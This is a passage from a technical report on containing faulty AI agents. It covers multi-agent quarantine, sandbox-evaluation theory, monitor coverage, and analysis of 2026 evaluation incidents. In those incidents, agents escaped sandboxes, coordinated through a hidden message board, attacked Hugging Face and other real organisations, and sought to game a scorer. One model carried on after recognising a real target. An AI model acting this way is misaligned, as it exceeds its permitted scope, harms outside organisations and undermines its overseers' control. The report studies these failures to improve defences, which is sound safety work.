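The second response is a minimum-cut problem. The controller weights each restriction by an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path from the bad data to a protected action. It considers a restriction only if the current time, plus a 50-millisecond allowance and the expected delay at that machine, is before the earliest moment the harmful action could happen. Because agents keep working during the calculation, the controller first imposes wide restrictions, waits until every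 machine has confirmed them and its records have caught up, and then lifts the unnecessary ones.

In one experiment, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks had typically used the bad data. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs. A separate automation agent never read the schedule, so its commands were healthy work.

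| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on bad data | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source did not help because the assistant had already read the schedule. Full quarantine worked no better than stopping the team in this case, but it does better when bad data has crossed from one team to another. In 54 runs of other workflows, stopping the team prevented all further harm in 15, while both forms of Airlock prevented it in all 54.

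The optimised cut looks worse in this table than in the summary figures. It kept the assistant answering after the alert, but none of those answers were correct. Zhan and colleagues had classed answers as unprotected, so the cut worked as intended, but a user might well have preferred no answer. The cut did better in a test with real lamps and language models, where the assistant went on to answer five of six questions correctly, compared with none under quarantine.

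Airlock's advantage over existing tools is clearer. In Google's A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the work at risk. Both forms of Airlock also prevented further harm in all 42 runs. In a typical run, quarantine kept 83 per cent of the work at risk and the cut kept all of it, though this difference was not statistically significant. The difference became large when affected agents kept starting new tasks, with quarantine keeping 54 per cent of the work and the cut 100 per cent.

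All these comparisons began with a correct alert, so they measure response, not detection. In another test, Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but these faults involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. A false calendar entry does neither, so another monitor has to detect it. Airlock also does not repair an agent's memory. It can contain only actions that have not happened yet, so it would not have helped against the single request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

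Zhan and colleagues say the current version also reaches its limit at roughly ten agents on three machines. With 63 simulated sites on two machines, the central records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm. The controller did detect the problem, and it never reported that it had contained the fault.

### What a sandbox test can support

Companies often try an agent in a sandbox before they trust it with real accounts. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts:

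S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

If the company in the running example tested its agent on isolated copies of its databases, U would be the agent and E the copies. The boundary B would include the network rules and the test credential. C would be everything the testers could vary, such as task wording and planted faults. M would be the monitoring, I the means of intervening, such as a stop button, and A the evidence the test leaves. R would be the residual risk, meaning whatever could still cross the boundary despite the controls.

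Singh and colleagues treat containment as one of 15 dimensions on which to grade a sandbox, from absent through weak and moderate to strong. To earn a strong grade for containment, the testers must have tried out the boundary and the means of intervention, since a diagram of them is not enough. For any claim D about the real world, the support is only as good as the weakest dimension that the claim needs:

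L(D) = the minimum of e(*d*), over every dimension *d* that D depends on

Here e(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*. One of the paper's examples is an agent that performs well on simulated websites and tools. The records may be excellent and the test easy to repeat, but the support for saying the agent is safe on real accounts is "absent" unless someone has shown that permissions would contain it there. By the same reasoning, if the company's agent completed 3,000 clean-up tasks without a mistake on an isolated copy, the company would learn a lot about how often the agent chooses the wrong target, but nothing about what the production credential gives access to.

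This usefully restrains optimistic conclusions, but both the grades and the choice of which dimensions a claim needs are judgements. Singh and colleagues report no experiments of their own to test the scheme. They also accept that strong grades throughout would not prove a system safe. Two controls can each look strong but depend on the same clock, sensor or authority. For example, a stop command is not an independent boundary if it waits in the same blocked queue as the agent's other commands.

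### The cost of tight containment

Containment can also prevent an agent from doing its job. Muruaga measured this on 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. When the system refused every action that needed approval, the agent's rate of completing the user's task fell by 13.9 percentage points. When a simulated person approved those actions, it fell by 8.6 points, which doesn't account for the time a real person would need or the mistakes they might make. Without approvals, the loss was 18.8 points on banking tasks and 4.0 on travel bookings. With approvals, the loss on travel disappeared.

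Restrictions can also make an agent's decisions worse. Jarmak cites an organisation that used internal agents for a year and reported that agents with very narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. She concludes that companies should set permissions to read and to make changes separately. An agent investigating a failed software release could read the logs, settings and current version, but not alter them. If it proposed restoring the previous version, a person would approve that one operation, and the temporary credential for it would expire afterwards.

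One approval might cover a fixed series of steps to update one service, so that approving doesn't become a reflex, while deletions and credential changes would still need separate approval. Jarmak acknowledges that the direct evidence for these practices comes from incident reports and individual organisations' experience, not controlled comparisons. The practices probably limit damage, but nobody has measured how much damage they prevent for each task they obstruct.

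The company in the running example would lose almost nothing by limiting the agent's credential to the test database, because the agent needs no other access to clean it up. The choice is harder for an agent that investigates problems across a whole business, because it may need to read nearly everything. A read-only credential would protect the data from deletion but not from disclosure.

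## The 2026 evaluation incidents described in these terms

Containment is especially important when a company deliberately makes an agent more dangerous. Developers test how well a model can break into computers by switching off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have and telling it to attack practice targets. In 2026, agents in such tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

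### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026, the company was running ExploitGym in July, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software vulnerability. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access but could all use an internal service that supplied software packages.

Agents used that service to leave each other messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

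OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

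OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. These agents had found a way to produce the required answers, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on this check, so the agents could have got full marks with the answers they already had.

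The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading, and acknowledge that they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so most of what is known about the warnings OpenAI received comes from the company itself.

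### Anthropic's and Google's tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began to check its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. They involved an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the environment was connected to the internet.

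Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company that shared the name. It gained access to several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year 2026 looked staged.
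- An unreleased research model compromised one company's application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three developers' cases and cites a Reuters report that the fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and occurred in January.

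Google's case is the least documented. According to statements Raftari collects from Reuters and *The Guardian*, Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations in May, during tests run by Irregular in an environment that was supposed to be closed. It used credentials without authorisation. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini believed the websites were within the scope of its test, and Google said Gemini stopped in all three instances. The company did not announce the incident at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Raftari found no technical report from Google and treats the causes as provisional.

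Anthropic's and Google's cases both involved Irregular, an unintended internet connection, and a fictional target with a real company's name. This could be a common-cause failure affecting two competing developers, although Raftari cautions that the evidence doesn't establish a shared technical cause. Either way, an evaluator that serves several developers is a shared dependency, and each developer should include it when listing failure domains.

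### The chain in each case

None of the three companies describes its incident in the vocabulary used here, so the classification below is an interpretation. The Google column is especially tentative.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Flaws in the package service; training that had rewarded working around restrictions; impossible tasks | An internet connection that should have been closed; a prompt that denied it existed | An internet connection that should have been closed; a fictional target with a real company's name |
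| Error | The agents' false belief about the scorer, and the plans they based on it | The belief that real systems were part of a simulation | The belief that real websites were in scope |
| Failure | Agents attack systems outside their tasks | Agents attack real organisations | Gemini enters real organisations' systems |
| Hazard | An agent with orders to attack and reduced safeguards can reach outsiders' systems | The same | The same, as far as the reports show |
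| Loss | Exposure of Hugging Face's credentials, private code and some data | Exposure of credentials and production data; harmful software on 15 systems | Unauthorised access, without damage in Google's judgement |
| Boundary assumed | Sandboxes with no uncontrolled route to the internet | A simulation with no internet | A closed environment |
| Boundary that existed | A network barrier that depended on a service the agents could exploit | No barrier to the internet | No effective barrier to the internet |
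| Warning signs | Misuse of the service from May; a security alert in June; an outage in July | Reasoning about real systems in transcripts that nobody had reviewed closely | Not public |
| Unsafe control actions | Staff do not stop a test when agents are misusing the service; staff restart tests before they understand the misuse; agents attack Hugging Face | Staff start tests when the environment is online; agents attack when the target is real; Opus 4.7 continues too long | Staff start tests when the environment is online; Gemini enters a system when its owner has not agreed |

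The hazard is nearly the same in every column, although the faults differ greatly. The start of the hazard at OpenAI is debatable. Agents first reached the internet through the package service in May, but the flaws that let them do so already existed. Under STPA's worst-case assumption, the hazard existed as soon as OpenAI connected capable agents to the service.

The belief that a real system is simulated could go in either of the first two rows. For the evaluation as a whole, the belief is an error caused by the open connection and the misleading prompt, which are faults. If the analyst draws the boundary around the model alone, the prompt is an external fault, and there must also be an internal fault that let the model dismiss evidence against what it had been told. If the analyst wants to explain why Mythos 5 published the software, the belief caused a faulty plan, so it is a fault for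 whatever part of the agent acted on it. All three descriptions follow from the 2004 definitions, but they lead to different repairs, because correcting the prompt would remove the external fault and leave the internal one.

The Opus 4.7 runs count against relying on the prompt alone. By the end, the model had dropped its false belief that its target was simulated, though in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A separate incident is stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain those actions.

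Anthropic's reading of the incidents seems to have shifted. In July, it called the first three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In a later assessment, it wrote that its checks before release had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". The two statements are compatible, since a deployment can have both an open connection and a misaligned model, but the first gave readers less reason to worry about the model.

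Whether the agents failed depends on their instructions. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden text, so an agent that attacked a real company arguably complied with a badly written specification. The case that OpenAI's agents failed is stronger, because their instructions restricted them to one specified weakness. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it anyway to help the group's research into cheating.

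### A defeated boundary and a missing one

At OpenAI, the agents got through a real boundary, whereas at Anthropic, and apparently at Google, there was no boundary. An engineer could have discovered that it was missing by trying to open a website from the test machine. Finding OpenAI's weaknesses would have taken somebody about as skilled and persistent as the agents, because some of them were previously unknown.

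OpenAI's boundary could become inadequate without anyone changing it. A package service that confined last year's agents might not confine this year's more capable ones, so a successful test of the boundary is valid only for agents of similar ability. Anthropic's evaluations had no such boundary and would have failed to confine even weak agents. Its agents needed only basic methods, and the company's assurance that they were offline rested on a misunderstanding with its partner.

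The two cases also differ in how much we can infer about the agent. Breaking out of a sandbox shows that an agent will work around a restriction. Using an open connection shows much less if the operator has told the agent that the whole environment is simulated, at least until the agent finds evidence that it isn't.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, which are different problems.

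By late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. In Thomas's scheme for loss scenarios, this advice counts as unsafe controller behaviour, because the responders had received substantially correct feedback.

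The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access, took the service offline, revoked their credentials and repaired the flaws it had identified. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. The feedback was unsafe because information that some staff had in June had not reached the people who needed it in July.

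The restart probably mattered more than the 27 June decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, so stopping the June run would have prevented the attack only if it had led OpenAI to investigate properly before launching more runs.

The repairs also dealt with only part of the problem, because wiping the service removed the wrong state that agents had left there but did not affect the faults in the model. According to Wijk and colleagues, the rebuilt service started with none of the old messages. Tests resumed, and by the next evening agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that the research model had gone through training while the earlier message board and internet route were available. Its reviews also found that agents' probing of their surroundings and their more serious unauthorised communication increased during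 a training run that contributed to the model.

Impossible tasks helped activate those faults. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Raftari argues that a persistent agent needs an acceptable way to give up, such as reporting that it is blocked. The figures are consistent with this argument, but they don't show that agents would have used such an option if OpenAI had offered it.

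### Agents that stopped

Anthropic's research model and Gemini both stopped only after they had entered somebody else's system. In this report's terms, the failure had already happened, so stopping could only limit the loss.

Anthropic notes that the one model to stop after recognising a real target was the newest of its three. It rightly warns against reading much into this, because the models had different tasks and saw different evidence. The research model saw a compromised machine in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, which may have been harder to explain away than what Mythos 5 saw. A fair comparison would put all three models in the same environment and reveal the same facts in the same order.

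Gemini's behaviour is harder to interpret. Raftari takes the fact that it stopped as evidence that it recognised its situation, but an agent might also stop because it has finished or has nothing left to try. The public statements do not explain why Gemini stopped, and Google has not published the logs, which could show the reason.

### A review that missed a case

Incidents like Anthropic's are hard to find because they are rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A large automated search was the sensible choice, but it missed the fourth incident. Raftari reports that Anthropic found it only after examining sessions that the first review had left out, so the search may have worked perfectly on the transcripts it covered.

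Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their collection of transcripts was by taking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The method needs a second record that doesn't depend on the transcripts. For Anthropic, that could be a network log of every outside connection, which reviewers could match against the transcripts.

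The delay was also a problem. The earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth became public more than seven months after it happened. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, which does little to rebut the objection. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

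Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate independently. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out, and covers the company's use of AI in its own research.

### What the companies changed

Both companies first reduced their exposure. OpenAI shut down the research model and, as Nolan (2026) reports, paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. A pause keeps agents away from a known hazard while engineers work on the faults, but it does not repair the faults by itself.

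The table pairs the main lasting changes with the links of the chain. OpenAI describes its measures in its technical report, and Raftari summarises most of Anthropic's. Some measures were still in development when the companies announced them.

| Change | Company | Link it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Validate outside test environments before using them | Anthropic | Fault: the open connection |
| Check that tasks can be solved | Anthropic | Fault: impossible tasks |
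| Discourage unsafe behaviour during training | Both | Fault: the model's disposition |
| State explicitly which targets are in scope | Anthropic | Error: false beliefs about targets |
| Monitor agents' reasoning and actions | Both | Error: detection before it causes a failure |
| Block suspicious tool calls automatically | Anthropic | The step from error to failure |
| Isolate high-risk agents more strongly, at OpenAI with two independent network layers | Both | Hazard: access to outsiders' systems |
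| Build tools to halt tests quickly, and settle who may decide to use them | OpenAI | The step from failure to loss, and the stop command that staff did not give |

Anthropic also added a pre-release test to look for the fault in the model before an outside test activates it. In this test, the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Google has not published a comparable list of changes.

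OpenAI's new monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would have changed the response on 27 June, because the responders knew the alert was genuine and would have been expected to pause. An hour would also have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines. But Mythos 5's harmful software was available for only about an hour, so a similar procedure at Anthropic might have been too slow, and automatic blocking is better suited to such cases.

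OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt its customers use. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave a few agents among tens of thousands that would still attack infrastructure, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

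Raftari proposes a check outside the agent that would apply before each action, *a*:

Allow(*a*) = 1[*a* ∈ A] · 1[resource(*a*) ∈ W] · 1[risk(*a*) < τ] · 1[*q* is valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false, so a single false condition blocks the action. A is the set of permitted actions, W the list of permitted resources, τ the highest acceptable risk, and *q* a current authorisation. In Gemini's case, the second condition should have blocked access to the real companies. But it would work only if W identified the practice targets by something more reliable than their names, because one shared its name with a real company.

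Raftari's way of scoring a whole test environment is less convincing. He scores six aspects from 0 to 1: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. Overall assurance is either the lowest score, which he calls conservative, or the product of all six if their failures are roughly independent. But the product is the more cautious measure, because it can never exceed the lowest score. If all six scores are 0.9, the lowest score is 0.9 and the product is 0.53.

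Multiplying also assumes that every layer must work for the test to be safe. If any layer could prevent the loss on its own, and the layers failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.999999. OpenAI's case falls between these extremes because its layers overlapped but several relied on the same package service. Unlike a single score, a fault tree would show which layers relied on that service.

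Raftari offers the framework as a research programme and has not yet tested it. The programme includes seven hypotheses, one of which is that agents allowed to stop after repeated failure will probe boundaries less without becoming much worse at tasks they can solve. Raftari also states what would count against the framework, such as evidence that simpler conventional controls work equally well at lower cost.

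## Which controls act at which transition

A control needs information about what is going wrong and the power to change what happens next. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders had largely correct information but advised that the run could continue. The power to stop an agent is also of little use if nobody learns of a deletion until it is over. A control must observe and change different things at each transition from fault to loss, so one that works well at one transition may be useless at the next.

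### Four means of dependability and the bow-tie diagram

Avižienis and colleagues sort the ways of making a system dependable into four groups. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of the faults already in it. Fault tolerance detects errors and recovers from them, so that the remaining faults don't cause failures. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults there are, how often they will occur and what they are likely to cause. Forecasting, which includes fault trees, doesn't interrupt anything itself but helps people decide where to put the other controls.

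Restoring a backup after the agent has failed is fault tolerance at the level of the company if the data is restored before customers notice, because the agent's failure is a fault for the company's booking service. Avižienis and colleagues similarly count repairs as fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the people who make them.

A bow-tie diagram puts one hazardous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and limiting controls go between the event and its consequences. The left half is roughly a simplified fault tree and the right half a simplified event tree. In the running example, the event could be the deletion of the live bookings. A narrower credential and a check on each deletion would go on the left, and the backups on the right.

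The diagram is easy to read but can mislead, because it shows each control as a separate barrier. The company could draw the credential's limits on the left and the backups on the right without noticing that one overbroad credential defeats both. Many bow-tie diagrams also use "hazard" for the dangerous activity or substance, such as a store of toxic gas, and use the knot for the moment when people lose control of it. In STPA's terms, the exposure of the company's data was a hazard for months before the event in the knot.

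### Before a fault becomes active

A control can prevent a fault only if it can check a proposed change against the requirement the change should meet, and block the change if it doesn't meet it. The change might be a new credential, a system prompt, a set of training examples or a reward. For instance, a program could compare each credential request with the task and reject any request for more access than the task needs. Such a control fails if the requirement is wrong, or if the fault enters by a route that nobody reviews, as Crane's token did.

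To remove a dormant fault, engineers have to search for it and have the authority to correct it. Avižienis and colleagues recommend looking for faults that have already caused errors in similar systems. After the PocketOS incident, for example, any company with a Railway token could have checked what its own token allowed. Tests and audits miss faults in the parts they don't exercise. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need to repeat the checks after each correction.

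A control can also keep a known fault dormant by recognising and then blocking or redirecting the input that would activate it. In prompt injection, the fault is the agent's tendency to follow instructions in the documents it reads. Wang and colleagues describe a defence called CaMeL, which separates the user's trusted instructions from untrusted data so that text on a web page can't determine the agent's next command. On AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, agents completed 77 per cent with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it.

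This approach works only for faults that somebody knows about. In the running example, the activating input was an ordinary request to clean up a test database. A filter's designer would have had no reason to block it without knowing that the credential was too broad, and in that case it would have been simpler to narrow the credential.

### Stopping an error from spreading

Once a fault is active, a control has to find the wrong item in the agent's state and remove it, along with everything the agent has derived from it, because removing only the visible symptom leaves the error in place. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the wrong state.

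Wang and colleagues examined how often such evidence was available in failed runs of multi-agent systems. They took the runs from two public collections, mostly from Who&When, in which teams of agents answer research questions. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, including the original fault, any evidence against the resulting error, any response, and the controls that could have helped. The researchers excluded one of the 96 completed records because its run had ended with a correct answer, which left 95 failures from six systems.

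The faults entered the Who&When runs early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of these, a verifying agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

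An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 per cent). The agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop.

This last result comes from a sample of only failed runs, so the study shows how recovery fails but not how often it works. If a response had completely removed the incorrect state, the run would often have succeeded and would not have been in the sample.

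The annotating model also judged which of 11 kinds of control would have observed the error and been able to act on the affected state. The table shows eight of these kinds, and a run can count under more than one.

| Control | Runs within its reach | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 70 | 11 |
| A task contract, fixed at the start, that states the goal, limits and authority | 64 | 17 |
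| Rechecking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| A policy check on each action | 30 | 3 |
| Saving and restoring the agents' state | 1 | 0 |

The last row seems to conflict with another finding, that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. The findings probably differ because a saved state doesn't detect anything, so it can't count as having observed the error. Something else has to establish that a restore is needed and how far back to go. In 56 other runs, even a perfectly timed restore would have failed, because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agents would have repeated it.

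These figures have serious limits. No human annotated a sample for comparison, although the model placed the start of the fault within one step of an existing human label in 59 per cent of the Who&When runs. Those labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, which is slightly different from where the fault started, so perfect agreement was unlikely. The reach of each control is also a judgement based on a written record. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the controls in place.

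The ranking probably doesn't apply to an agent that can delete databases. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. A policy check on each action ranks low in the table partly because these agents had few dangerous actions to check. In the running example, that check could be the last control before the data is deleted.

A simple model in the same paper, with invented numbers, illustrates why recovery deserves attention. At each step, an agent in a correct state has a 3 per cent chance of making an error, and an agent with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, only about 10 per cent of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure. If an agent with an error also has a 25 per cent chance per step of correcting it, the proportion rises to about 60 per cent. Halving the chance of making an error instead would raise the proportion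 only to about 31 per cent.

### How long an error stays correctable

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger and more uniform set of runs. It combined seven models with three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. This gave 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. The models date from 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the sequence of events is still informative.

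For each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on course (about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16). The runs had a median length of 27 steps. "Error" here means a wrong step, not a wrong state.

The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step. This is compatible with the median positions above, because the median of the individual gaps need not equal the gap between the two medians. The gaps varied widely. About 39 per cent of decisive errors left no step in which to correct them, while 239 runs stayed correctable for more than ten steps.

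In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. Displaying the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

Both studies found that faults enter early and that agents often have the information they need to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of decisive errors to the misuse or neglect of available information, and only 33 per cent to a lack of knowledge or ability. The studies seem to disagree about when evidence of a fault appears because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted anything that contradicted the agent's belief, even if an agent had to compare two documents to notice it, and in their 95 runs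 this evidence was often there when the fault entered. Zhao and colleagues looked for the first observable sign that the run had gone wrong, which came about ten steps after the fault.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs, which the other study could not do. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71 per cent of them. Signs of trouble were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92 per cent of the successful runs and only 37 per cent of the failed ones. Detection alone is therefore not enough, although harder tasks may explain some of the difference, because they produce errors that are harder to correct.

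They then tested whether another model could detect the point of no return as it happened. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had passed it. Its alarms were right 82 per cent of the time. However, it caught only 18 per cent of the cases when it was given only the task's name, and 29 per cent when it was also given the main requirements. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of detection rate coverage, the probability that a protective technique works when the error it is meant for occurs. The median warning time was zero, so the monitor mostly confirmed failures that were already beyond correction.

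"Beyond correction" means only that the agent did not recover. A person or another program might still have rescued some of these runs, so the one-step window better indicates how quickly agents must correct themselves than how quickly an outside control must act.

### At the interface with the outside world

The last chance to prevent the failure is when the agent issues a command. A control at this point must observe the command's real target and the authorised task, and be able to block the command. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends sending every tool call, credential request and external message through a checkpoint that the agent can't disable or alter.

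A control can easily lose the power to refuse an action. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action. For example, a reviewing program might comment that a deletion looks wrong while the agent's credential still allows it.

Even an effective gate can fail if its rules don't cover the dangerous case, or if each action looks harmless on its own but the sequence is harmful. The situation can also change after the check. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests one version of its code and releases the next. In the running example, a colleague might move a test database into live use just after the gate has approved its deletion. The provider can guard against this by deleting the database only if its status hasn't changed since the check.

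### Whether there is time to prevent the loss

Controls on a hazard have to observe the state of the whole company, not just the agent. They must check whether one command could destroy the bookings and every copy, whether the live bookings are complete, and whether a usable backup exists. They must also be able to change permissions, storage locations or how quickly deletions take effect. Moving the backups out of the credential's reach ends the exposure, unless the backups and the live bookings still share a dependency such as a storage volume.

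After the deletion, the company faces the hazard of missing live data and has to respond before this becomes a permanent loss. The response is quick enough only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(loss)

where *t*(loss) is the time from the start of the hazard to the loss. Airlock, the system for containing bad data, applies a version of this condition when it chooses restrictions.

Suppose the agent deletes the live database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the provider takes the database offline immediately but keeps the data for 48 hours. If a monitor takes 5 minutes to raise an alert, the person on duty takes 20 minutes to decide what to do, and cancelling the deletion takes 5 minutes, the company recovers its bookings after 30 minutes. But if the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody opens until 8 a.m. on Monday, detection alone takes 62 hours and the data is gone. Without the 48-hour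 delay, and with the backups deleted too, even the 30-minute response would not recover the data.

Each loss has its own deadline. If the first customers arrive at 8 a.m. on Saturday, the company has 14 hours to avoid interrupting its service, but 48 hours to avoid losing the bookings permanently.

A company can meet the condition by responding faster or by giving itself more time. More time is usually better for a destructive command, because people can't reliably respond within seconds. A gate that holds each deletion until a check has finished works like a delay, because the agent can't do any damage while it waits, whereas a monitor that only observes has to keep up with the agent. But extra time doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. If the agent had corrupted some bookings instead of deleting them, the company might have discovered this only after its last good backup had expired.

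### Why rollback cannot undo effects outside the system

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. Many agent tools offer it, and it works well for files and notes within that state. It can't undo a payment, because the bank's record of the payment is outside the saved state. Rollback can even make matters worse, since an agent restored to a point before the payment may have no record of having paid.

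*ACRFence* (2026) describes how this can lead to a second payment. Conventional software usually repeats a request with the same reference number, so the bank can recognise the repeat. After a restore, a language model may generate the request again with a different number, so the bank accepts it as a new transfer. The paper lists reports of related problems across 12 agent frameworks, such as tools that run again when an agent resumes.

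The same uncertainty arises without a rollback when a service completes a request but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models on 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. Each trial ran once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. In the trials where they had shown they could do the task, they recovered correctly from the lost confirmation only 46.7 per cent of the time.

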